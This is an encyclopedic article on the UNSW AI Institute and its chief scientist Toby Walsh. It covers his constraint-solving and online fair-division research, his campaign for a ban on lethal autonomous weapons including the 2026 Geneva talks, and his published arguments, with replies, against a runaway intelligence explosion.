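# The UNSW AI Institute and Toby Walsh on autonomous weapons, superintelligence and Australian AI policy

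## The institute, its chief scientist and their research

The UNSW AI Institute, or UNSW.ai, links researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), data science and machine learning at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Its chief scientist is Toby Walsh, a British computer scientist and professor of AI at the university.

Walsh also plays a large part in public debate about AI. Since 2015 he has helped organise open letters calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. He doubts many of the warnings that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task) will bring existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In Australia he presses for AI-specific laws, and he was one of the 12 members of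 a temporary expert group that advised the federal government, as Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms* notes.

Journalists tend to introduce Walsh by his title at the institute, which can make his opinions look like the institute's. Whether they are depends on what kind of organisation the institute is.

### What kind of body the institute is

The UNSW AI Institute held its launch on 13 September 2022, and described itself then as a university-wide institute supporting over 300 academics who work on AI, data science and machine learning or apply them in their own fields. The academics work for the faculties, from engineering and medicine to law and the arts, rather than for the institute, which connects them. Their number has since grown to more than 350 researchers, according to the National AI Centre's *UNSW AI Institute* entry in the federal government's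 directory of AI organisations.

The UNSW AI Institute's stated objectives are to bring disciplines together in teaching and research, take part in public discussion of AI and help turn research into commercial products. The membership terms in its *AI Institute Membership Guide* are those of a network. Full members are active researchers, who get help with grants and partnerships, a place on the website and early invitations to joint projects. In return, they attend events, send in news of their work and acknowledge the institute in papers and grant applications "where relevant". Anyone with a university email address can apply to be an associate member, and outside collaborators or interested members of the public can become "friends". An acknowledgement in a paper is therefore evidence that its author belongs to the network, but only weak evidence that the institute planned or funded the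 research.

The institute itself runs events, workshops and training for members, and has a podcast, *Surfing the datawave*. It sells expertise to businesses through joint prototype development, consulting on where they could use AI, and executive courses. In 2023 it also made a submission to a federal consultation on AI regulation. The UNSW Allens Hub (2023), the university's law and technology centre, made a separate one, although it is affiliated with the institute. The hub noted that the definition of AI in the government's discussion paper would leave out expert systems, and that the institute's submission raised other issues with the definition. It added that such differences are not necessarily a problem, because no single definition of AI suits every purpose.

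Walsh's books, newspaper articles and open letters are his own, not the institute's. The institute also does not organise all of his appearances at the university. Another UNSW institute, the Australian Human Rights Institute, held a public debate on AI and human rights in September 2026 with Walsh on the panel, as its *Has AI and big tech opted out of human rights?* shows.

The institute gives no budget on its home page or in its membership guide. Walsh's research has had separate support from a Laureate fellowship on trustworthy AI, awarded by the Australian Research Council, the federal agency that funds university research. He declares the fellowship in the author's note to *Is the Australian government doing enough to mitigate AI risks?*

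The institute's leadership has changed several times in four years. Haris Aziz, a UNSW computer scientist, was interim director at the launch. Michael Thielscher later held the post, and Sue Keay succeeded him in early 2025, as Brookes reported in *Gig Guide*. Keay is still the director. The university's vice-chancellor, Attila Brungs (2026), called her "head of our AI Institute" in a speech on 3 June 2026. She comes from robotics, holds a doctorate in earth sciences and founded Australia's peak body for the robotics industry, according to her UNSW staff page, *Dr Sue Keay*. Mary-Anne Williams was a deputy director until May 2026, when the Commonwealth Bank hired her as its chief AI scientist (Reuters, *Commonwealth Bank of Australia names Mary-Anne Williams as chief AI scientist*, 2026). Alex Antic, another deputy director, heads AI strategy at the university's Canberra campus, according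 to UNSW's *Mr Alex Antic*.

Judging by its membership, little of the UNSW AI Institute's work seems to concern AI safety in the sense of keeping very capable AI systems under control. None of the 48 entries on its *Affiliate groups* page has "AI safety" or "alignment" in its name. Many are groups that use AI or work in related fields, on subjects such as solar cells, harmful algae, astrobiology, water and genomics. The nearest matches are a group on trusted autonomy, a national research centre on automated decision-making, the Allens Hub and a cyber security institute. Names are a crude measure, since a robotics or machine learning laboratory may well do safety work that its name doesn't mention. The government directory describes the institute's focus as "safe, ethical and human-centred AI", but in that entry the phrase covers responsible products in general, such as tools for medical diagnosis.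 Keay's public emphasis is economic. In UNSW's *How artificial intelligence can best boost Australia's future living standards* (2026), she argued that AI could lift Australia's productivity, but warned that unless the country builds AI of its own, most of the profit would go to American companies that pay little Australian tax.

The affiliates also include the UNSW Defence Research Institute, whose contact is a vice-admiral, and the UNSW AI Institute's External Advisory Board has a member from DST, the Australian defence department's research arm. These ties are a further reason not to assume that everyone in the network supports Walsh's campaign against autonomous weapons.

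### Walsh's research

Walsh studied mathematics and theoretical physics at Cambridge and took a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh. He later became scientific director of NICTA, then Australia's national centre for information technology research. Computer scientists know him mainly for his work on exact search and proof, an older kind of AI than language models. Programs of this kind look for a solution that meets stated conditions, or show that none exists.

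Constraint solving is the most practical branch. The user states a set of unknowns, the values each may take and the rules a solution must obey. In routing delivery trucks, for instance, the unknowns are which truck makes which stop and in what order, and the rules limit loads and working hours. The solver tries partial plans, works out which options each choice rules out, and backs up when it reaches a dead end. Satisfiability is the special case in which every unknown is either true or false. Take the conditions "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y". The first two force y to be true and the third requires it to be false, so no solution exists. Problems with millions of conditions need clever algorithms, which engineers use to check chips and software. Walsh co-edited standard handbooks on both subjects, and in 2015 the Association for Constraint Programming gave him its research excellence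 award.

His third field is social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, such as who wins an election or how to divide goods. Researchers can prove that a rule for doing this has certain strengths and flaws, and computer scientists also study how hard it is to cheat. Walsh leads the university's Algorithmic Decision Theory group, and with Nicholas Mattei he built PrefLib, a public library of preference data for testing such rules.

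Walsh has written several books for general readers. *It's Alive!* (2016) covers the history and present state of AI, *2062* (2018) covers its possible effects on society, and *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022) covers its ethics. He also wrote *Faking It* (2023) and *God AI*, which is about superintelligence. In 2023 he won a Eureka Prize, one of Australia's main science awards, for promoting the public understanding of science.

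### The food bank problem

Walsh and his colleagues' work with Food Bank Australia is a good example of their research. The charity collects donated food and passes it on to other charities. The researchers first helped to build an app that used their own solver to plan its truck routes. They then studied who should get the food, and published the work as *Online Fair Division* (Aleksandrov, Aziz and colleagues, 2015), with Walsh as fourth author.

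Economists and computer scientists had studied fair division for decades, but mostly in cases where all the goods are available at the start. At a food bank, donations arrive through the day and somebody must allocate each one almost at once, without knowing what will come next, which is why the problem is called "online". The goods are mostly indivisible, and the charities receiving them have no money to bid with, so under the paper's rules each charity says only whether it wants each item.

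Under the first rule, LIKE, the food bank picks at random among the charities that say yes, giving each the same chance. Under the second, BALANCED LIKE, it picks at random among whichever of those charities have received the fewest items so far.

A small example from the paper shows the difference. Three items, a, b and c, arrive in that order. Charity 1 wants all three, charity 2 wants a and c, and charity 3 wants only b. Each charity values an item at 1 if it wants it and 0 otherwise.

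With LIKE, each item has exactly two takers, so three separate coin tosses decide who gets what. On average, charity 1 gets 1.5 items, charity 2 gets one and charity 3 gets half an item. But one time in eight, charity 1 wins every toss and the other two get nothing. All three charities get something only if charity 3 wins b and the other two get one each of a and c, which happens one time in four.

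With BALANCED LIKE, charities 1 and 2 toss for a, and the rest of the day depends on who wins:

- If charity 1 wins a, it now has more than its rivals. Item b goes to charity 3 and item c to charity 2, and everyone has one item.
- If charity 2 wins a, charities 1 and 3 are both empty-handed and toss for b. Should charity 3 win, charity 1 gets c, and again everyone has one item. Should charity 1 win, it is level with charity 2, the two toss for c, and charity 3 gets nothing.

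All three are now served three times in four instead of one in four. The average for Charity 3, which has the fewest chances, rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

The problem is the first toss. If charity 1 wins a, it ends up with only one item, because it then loses both b and c. If it loses a, it can expect 1.25 items. Charity 1 is therefore better off losing a, and it can make sure of that by pretending not to want it. Under LIKE, the same lie would reduce its expected total by half an item, since the result of the first toss doesn't affect the later ones.

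| | LIKE, all honest | BALANCED LIKE, all honest | BALANCED LIKE, charity 1 refuses a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity 1, average items | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| Charity 2, average items | 1 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| Charity 3, average items | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all three get something | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Aleksandrov and colleagues give the two averages for charity 1 under BALANCED LIKE, and the other entries follow from the same branches. Charity 2 gains from the lie without doing anything, while charity 3 loses, dropping to what it would have had under LIKE.

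The same pattern holds in general. LIKE is strategy-proof, meaning that no charity can raise its expected benefit by misreporting what it wants, even if it knows every item still to come and what all the others want. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a charity may not lose anything by misreporting either. Suppose ten charities each want a different item, but all of them bid for everything. No charity would gain by bidding only for the item it wants, yet each has only a one in ten chance of getting that item. The problem disappears if taking an unwanted item is even slightly burdensome, as it surely is with a pallet of food.

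BALANCED LIKE is strategy-proof only when there are two charities and both value every item at either 0 or 1. How much this matters in practice is debatable. Charity 1 could gain by refusing item a only because it knew that items b and c were coming. A risk-averse charity without that knowledge will accept the food it is offered. Strategic bidding by one charity can also slightly improve the worst-off charity's average outcome, as a six-item example in the paper shows.

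The researchers measured fairness by envy, where a charity envies another if it would rather have the other's share. LIKE produces no envy before any coin is tossed, because everyone who wants an item has the same chance of getting it. Afterwards, the envy can be as large as the whole day's donations. If all items are worth 0 or 1, BALANCED LIKE also produces no envy beforehand, and afterwards no charity can prefer another's share by more than one item. With k charities, it also guarantees each charity at least one item for every k that it wants. Each time a charity with nothing loses an item it wants, another charity with nothing receives its first item, and there are only k − 1 others.

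All of this depends on the items being worth about the same. Suppose charity 2 values a at 1 and b at 9, while charity 1 has no use for a and values b at 10. Charity 2 honestly asks for a, gets it, and is then no longer eligible for b. It ends with 1, while LIKE would have given it 5.5 on average. If it valued b at 900 instead of 9, its average loss would grow from 4.5 to 450. Counting items is therefore a poor way to be fair when one item is a box of lettuce and the next is a truckload of meat.

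The researchers also ran simulations with two to five charities and two to ten items. BALANCED LIKE did better for the worst-off charity in all of them, whether or not the charities bid honestly. The researchers advised food banks to consider BALANCED LIKE if they can bundle donations into packages of similar value, and to prefer LIKE if they cannot.

They had not yet used either rule, and wanted first to allow for charities that feed different numbers of people and so deserve different shares. Later, *Expected Outcomes and Manipulations in Online Fair Division* (2020) examined how a charity could compute a lie that would benefit it under BALANCED LIKE, and *Online fair division with arbitrary entitlements* (2023) extended the analysis to charities with unequal claims.

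## The campaign for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons

Walsh began campaigning against autonomous weapons in July 2015, seven years before the UNSW AI Institute opened, and has worked with other researchers and campaign groups. They have focused mostly on the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose member governments meet in Geneva and can restrict particular kinds of weapon by adding protocols to the treaty. In November 2026, the treaty's 128 parties failed to agree to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons.

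### The open letters

Walsh and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies, released the first letter at the International Joint Conference on AI (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it, along with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other public figures. By August 2017 it had over 20,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a UNSW press release.

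The text, which Walsh reprinted in The Conversation, covers weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a set description and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people make all the targeting decisions for them. The signatories wanted a ban narrower than this definition, covering only "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the main authors, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that nobody was discussing a ban on smart anti-missile missiles, since they don't kill anyone.

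The letter does not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control". Walsh said the organisers had been deliberately imprecise about autonomy to leave diplomats room to bargain. He admitted there were "many shades of grey", and that "fire and forget" weapons, which need no human guidance after launch, already sound a lot like autonomous ones.

In October 2015 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, invited Walsh to address a side event at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York. According to Electronics News, he planned to press member states for a complete ban and said that arms manufacturers and technologically advanced militaries, including those of the US, Israel, the UK and China, were resisting one. In December 2016 the CCW's parties agreed to begin formal talks in a group of government experts. Walsh says the letter helped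 bring this about. It may have, but the CCW had already held a meeting on the subject in April 2015, before the letter came out.

The second letter, in August 2017, came from 116 founders of AI and robotics companies in 26 countries, including Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. Walsh, one of its organisers, released it at that year's IJCAI in Melbourne. The release was meant to coincide with the expert group's first meeting, which the UN had cancelled because a few states hadn't paid their contributions.

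News reports described this letter too as a call for a ban, but it does not contain the word "ban". IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* includes the full text. The founders asked the CCW's parties to work at preventing an arms race and protecting civilians, and finally to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The demand for a ban appears in the press release from UNSW's engineering faculty, including in comments by Walsh and several signatories. A founder who preferred weaker rules could therefore have signed the letter in good conscience. The letter also omits the 2015 definition and exclusions and the phrase "meaningful human control". It adds one new danger, weapons "hacked to behave in undesirable ways".

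In November 2017, shortly before the postponed talks opened, AI researchers in Australia and Canada also wrote to their prime ministers, Malcolm Turnbull and Justin Trudeau, asking them to support a ban. Walsh was among the Australians.

### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 the Korea Times reported that KAIST, a leading South Korean university, had opened a military AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and linked the centre to a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Walsh organised a boycott in response. The 56 signatories, from 30 countries, said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Crowder (2018) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they had already asked for this assurance without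 success.

This time KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, answered within days. He denied any intention of developing such weapons and gave the assurance in almost the same words as the letter. Walsh consulted the other signatories and they called off the boycott on 9 April, as Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) records. The signatories clearly won a public commitment, but it is harder to know whether they changed any research, since KAIST said it had never planned to build autonomous weapons and the agreement rested on the president's word.

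The episode also shows how unclear "meaningful human control" is. The phrase means that people must keep real control over the use of force, and most of the argument is about what counts as real control. One of the centre's first projects was an unmanned submarine, and according to NDTV, Walsh told reporters he didn't see how anyone could establish such control over a vessel that was underwater and unable to communicate. Its commanders could make it surface to receive permission before each attack, but that would reveal its position. They could instead set limits before it left port on where it could go, for how long and what it could attack. Some governments would accept those limits as human control, but under the 2015 definition the submarine would still be selecting its own targets.

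### Russia's ban on Walsh

In June 2022 Russia indefinitely banned Walsh and 119 other Australians from entering the country. The foreign ministry said it was responding to Western sanctions and to the "spreading of false information about Russia". Writing in The Conversation, Walsh attributed his inclusion to an interview he had given the newspaper The Australian in April. His explanation is a reasonable guess, because the journalist who wrote the article was the only technology reporter on the list.

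The interview was about the POM-3, a Russian landmine used in Ukraine. A seismic sensor detects approaching footsteps, and a charge then throws the warhead about a metre into the air, where it explodes. Walsh says Russia claimed the mine had AI that could recognise friendly soldiers. He called this absurd, because the footsteps of Russian and Ukrainian soldiers produce the same vibrations. In *AI expert dismisses Russian weapons' claim as bogus*, the journalist, Griffith, described a different claim, that the mine could tell soldiers from civilians. Walsh's point about footsteps is a weaker answer to that claim, since a soldier with a heavy pack might conceivably walk differently from most civilians.

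### The arguments for and against a ban

The 2015 letter mainly argues that if one major military power develops autonomous weapons, others will follow, leading to an arms race. It predicts that the weapons will become cheap to mass-produce because they need no rare materials, and that some will reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. It therefore calls on governments to ban them before the race begins.

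Mary-Anne Williams, who later became a deputy director of the UNSW AI Institute, signed that letter but had doubts by 2017. She told IEEE Spectrum that a ban would be very hard to enforce, and that it might stop countries such as Australia from developing "defensive killer robots" while others ignored it. Walsh had already answered both points in 2015, arguing that armies could still use any defensive technology they liked, and that terrorists would have to develop the weapons themselves because no company would sell them. His argument about defensive technology is weak, because the same drone can defend a base or attack a town, and Walsh wrote that a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into an offensive weapon. His argument about terrorists is better, although Williams pointed out that people can already drop bombs from off-the-shelf drones.

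The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), so the campaign can no longer easily argue that the arms race has yet to start. A treaty could now at best slow the race and limit what the weapons may do.

Walsh also argues that autonomous weapons will be new weapons of mass destruction. The size of an attack with piloted drones depends on how many trained people will take part. With autonomous drones, a small group could launch thousands at once. Mark Gubrud, an arms control researcher who signed the 2015 letter, thought some of these fears were overblown. He told Communications of the ACM that autonomy would multiply a military's strength only modestly, and would not let North Korea defeat the United States. But killing large numbers of civilians takes much less force than defeating an army, so Gubrud's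 objection does not necessarily refute Walsh's argument.

Another argument for a ban is that autonomous weapons would make wars more likely. Leaders hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers will die, and that restraint weakens if machines do the fighting. Williams accepts this reasoning even though she doubts that a ban would work. But the argument applies equally to other weapons that keep soldiers out of danger, including cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, which the 2015 letter doesn't cover.

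The campaigners also make an argument about accountability. The law of war works by holding people responsible for unlawful attacks. Nobody can punish a machine, and if the machine chose the target, a commander can say that no person did. One reply is to hold the commander responsible for sending it. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the first person to sign the 2017 letter, favoured records that would trace each use of force to whoever authorised it. He added that it was an open question whether that person authorises the release of one weapon or the pursuit of a target for a set time. Blaming the commander for a particular death becomes less fair as the authorisation becomes longer and less specific.

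Walsh's last main argument is that machines cannot reliably distinguish combatants from civilians. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires fighters to make this distinction, so he argues that leaving it to machines will lead to unlawful killing. "I worry more about stupid AI than smart AI", he told IEEE Spectrum in 2017, speaking of the short term.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott all of KAIST over one laboratory. He has long argued that robots with good enough sensors, and software that blocks unlawful attacks, might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Soldiers commit war crimes out of fear, anger and exhaustion, he argues, and often shoot early because waiting could kill them. A robot has no such emotions and can be sacrificed, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed.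 Arkin doesn't say that existing robots can do better than soldiers, and has supported a moratorium until they can.

Walsh accepts some of this. In 2015 he said that AI could identify targets more accurately and might prevent mistakes such as the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but he wanted people to make the final decision to fire. One reply to Arkin is that an army that can install ethical software can also remove it, and the 2017 letter's warnings about despots and hackers are consistent with that reply. The argument that machines are not capable enough is still the one most likely to become outdated. AI can already recognise a rifle much more easily than it could in 2017, although judging whether the man holding it is a fighter, a farmer or someone about to surrender remains harder. Walsh also has a moral objection that does not depend on how accurate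 the machines are. He regards letting a machine decide who lives and who dies as crossing "an ethical red line".

Evan Ackerman, who covers robotics for IEEE Spectrum, combined Arkin's point with a practical one in an article opposing the first letter. He argued that the technology was too useful and too widely available for any ban to prevent armed robots, so it would be better to make them behave ethically. Russell, Walsh and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, replied in the same magazine that treaties on chemical and biological weapons face similar difficulties and are still worth having. The magazine's 2017 article described the questions about a ban as largely unresolved, and favoured "verifiable accountability" over a ban that might not be enforceable.

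Verification is the most serious practical problem. The same drone can wait for its operator's approval or attack without it, and an army could switch between the two with a software update. Gariepy said he had found no feature that marks the step to full autonomy and that an outsider could easily audit. Walsh concedes that a ban wouldn't stop the technology and relies on stigma instead. His precedent is the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons, in force since 1998. Surgeons use much the same technology, yet no arms company sells lasers for blinding soldiers. The comparison is flawed because a soldier blinded by a laser is evidence that somebody broke the rules, while an autonomous drone may leave the same wounds as a piloted one.

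Some governments say that no new treaty is necessary. The US prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so an autonomous weapon that cannot comply is already illegal to use, and one that can comply needs no ban. Supporters of a treaty answer that the weapons raise entirely new problems. Existing law has no rule on how much a person must know or decide before a machine attacks.

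Australia had no formal position in 2015, but has since adopted one close to that of the US. In a 2019 paper for the CCW, it described control as building up in layers, from design and legal review to training and rules of engagement. In 2023, it joined the US, the UK and others in proposing draft articles based on existing law. Walsh complained in 2022 that Australia had "taken a back seat" on autonomous weapons after leading efforts against chemical and biological ones.

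### Autonomy in current wars

Much of the military AI now in use falls outside the 2015 definition, which doesn't cover software that only proposes targets as long as a person decides on each attack. Israel and the US have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). But the human decision can become a formality. The US military reportedly aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. A single officer would have 3.6 seconds for each, while a hundred officers sharing the work would have six minutes, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people check the targets and what information they see.

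Drones that choose and strike targets by themselves seem to be much rarer. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armies have deployed them in a few instances, but there has been no widespread rollout. Walsh said in July 2025 that algorithms increasingly control the drones in Ukraine, and that this was handing them life-and-death decisions that only people used to make. But not all algorithmic control goes that far. If a pilot picks a target and the drone flies itself the last stretch, the drone has some autonomy, but a human still decided on the attack.

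In UNSW's *AI Insider* (2025), Walsh spoke as one of 12 members of the Global Commission on the Responsible Use of AI in the Military, which advises governments. He did not oppose all military AI, and praised its use for clearing mines, logistics and sorting through satellite images. He thought Australia had a duty to help build international agreement because it makes and sells this technology. His examples were an autonomous fighter plane that Australia is developing with Boeing and an uncrewed patrol boat from Ocius, a UNSW spin-out.

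### The Geneva conference of November 2026

At the CCW's review conference, from 16 to 21 November 2026, governments were to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so. In October an Irish-led group of 50 states had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Seven of the keenest states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish a binding treaty within a year. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

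Russia, the US and Israel opposed binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The UK, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted them. France and Germany had both joined the October call for a negotiating mandate, but in Geneva France asked for a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany asked for an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. China expressed support for a new protocol or at least willingness to accept one, according to the Guardian.

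Because the CCW works by consensus, any one of its parties can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks continued informally. The US proposed five more years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans were at least looking for a compromise, whereas the Russians were filibustering. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, followed the drafting. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank:

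- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the draft had "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law. During the night this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
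- At about 2 am on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 am, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions because they feared the talks would end without an agreement, as a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Russia could accept that outcome, so it had little reason to concede anything. The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts is due to report in 2028. The instrument need not be binding, and Russia and the US can each still veto one that is.

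Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass was either half full or half empty. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark called it an empty agreement and urged states to take the issue to another assembly, which would free them from the veto. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier disarmament treaties, says that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, and 164 states had joined it by 2022. Russia had not joined, so the ban did not bind it when it used POM-3 mines in Ukraine.

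## Walsh's arguments about superintelligence and human extinction

Many warnings about superintelligence start from an idea the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and it is now more commonly called the technological singularity.

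Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. He argued that this runaway growth was improbable, but still predicted that AI would overtake people in 30 or 40 years. He thought people might have to program much of this superhuman AI "painfully" themselves.

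He also noted that how much a machine's intelligence grows depends on the scale used to measure it. If one researcher measures it as 1, 2, 4 and 8, another can take base-2 logarithms and report a steady rise of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Walsh assumed for the sake of argument that some reasonable scale exists. There is no agreed scale, so any claim that a machine is "twice as intelligent", including those in the examples below, is only an illustration.

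Walsh makes six arguments in the paper. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had made similar arguments a year earlier, replied to each in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He thanked Walsh for encouraging the reply and concluded that a singularity might not happen but probably would.

### Fast dogs and the human level

Computer chips are much faster than brain cells, and believers in the singularity often treat this as a decisive advantage. Walsh replied that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answered that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game.

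A more basic problem with the analogy is that Walsh had already granted that AI will reach human level, and speeding up a human-level mind is very different from speeding up a dog. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that such an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that speed, it would get through a year's thinking in about half a minute. Its research would speed up by much less, because it would still have to wait for experiments to finish, including the training of new models. Walsh's argument works against the idea that faster chips will make a limited program intelligent, but it doesn't apply to a fast machine that is already as capable as a scientist.

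Walsh's "anthropocentric" argument is that human intelligence is "nothing special". Copernicus and Darwin showed that people tend to overrate their own importance, and Walsh saw no reason why AI should start to improve rapidly once it reaches our level, as writers such as Bostrom expect. He allowed that there might be a tipping point at some other level. One objection is that only humans can design new intelligence. Walsh answered that this assumes what it is meant to prove, that we are clever enough to build the machine that starts the process.

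Yampolskiy replied with the Church–Turing thesis, on which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. That does make human intelligence special in one sense, but an old laptop is universal in the same sense and doesn't redesign itself. A better reply is that people currently do AI research, so progress could plausibly speed up once a machine does it as well as they do. Progress also doesn't have to slow down near human level. As Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem*, Go programs went in a year from never beating a human professional to never losing to one. Walsh's argument therefore removes one reason for expecting a take-off at human level, but gives no reason to think it won't happen slightly above or below that level.

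### Diminishing returns and limits

In most AI research, early gains are easy and later ones are hard. Walsh pointed out that a system could therefore improve itself forever and still gain only a limited amount. Suppose it starts at level 1, its first improvement adds 1/2, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before. After n improvements its level is 2 − 1/2ⁿ, which never reaches 2. Believers in the singularity usually assume a constant percentage gain instead. At 10% per generation, the system passes 2 at the eighth improvement, and its level grows without bound.

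Yampolskiy replied that diminishing gains can also add up without bound, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on.

| Improvements made | Each gain half the last | Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... | Steady 10% gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 3.02 | 2.59 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 5.20 | about 13,800 |

The reply is mathematically correct, but the system in the middle column needs 12,366 improvements to reach level 10, which is too slow to call an explosion. Yampolskiy's other reply is more useful. He argues that a system that gets better at research may also find bigger improvements, so its returns need not diminish.

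Both men count improvements but leave out how long each one takes. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last but takes 20% longer, intelligence grows only about as fast as the square root of time. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, an unlimited number of them would fit into twice the time the first one took. Diminishing returns remain a serious possibility, and only evidence about real AI research can show which pattern holds.

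Walsh also argued that intelligence may have limits. Some would be physical, such as the speed of light. Others might emerge from complexity, as with Dunbar's number, the observation that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He accepted that the physical limits are probably much higher for machines than for brains, but saw little reason to assume that every limit is far above human intelligence. Yampolskiy answered that the limits may be so high that a system never comes near them.

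For anyone worried about losing control of AI, where the limit lies matters far more than whether there is one. Suppose people are at level 1, the limit is 1,000 and each generation closes half the remaining gap. A system that starts at our level reaches 500.5, then 750.25, then about 875. Its gains halve each time, as in Walsh's example, so by his definition there is no singularity, but after one step the system is already about 500 times our level. If the limit were 2, people might be able to cope by working together, but Walsh gives no argument that it is that low.

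His last argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how many steps it takes to solve a problem. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer that can perform 2⁴⁰ steps in the time available can solve problems up to size 40. Doubling its speed raises this to 41, and making it 1,024 times faster raises it only to 50. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however fast it runs.

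Yampolskiy accepted all this but replied that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve such problems, and that there are plenty of other problems. Walsh conceded that the theory is mostly about worst cases, while AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work in practice. For example, every known method for satisfiability, one of Walsh's own subjects, takes exponential time on the worst cases, yet engineers routinely solve instances with millions of conditions. People face the same limits, so an AI could outdo them without overcoming any. The argument rules out an all-knowing machine, but not one much more capable than we are.

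### Whether AI can improve AI

The "meta-intelligence" argument is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Walsh thought this one of the strongest arguments against the singularity. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, he wrote, but this had not made the systems any better at inventing learning algorithms. Those improvements had been "hard won" by people. Similarly, people can learn new skills but find it much harder to become better learners in general.

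Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, so it would improve its successors if that is possible. But he admitted that nobody knew whether it was, and called this objection "probably the strongest" of the six. He also did not address how quickly the improvements would come. A machine could be better than any human researcher and still find each advance harder than the last.

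Researchers can now partly test this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

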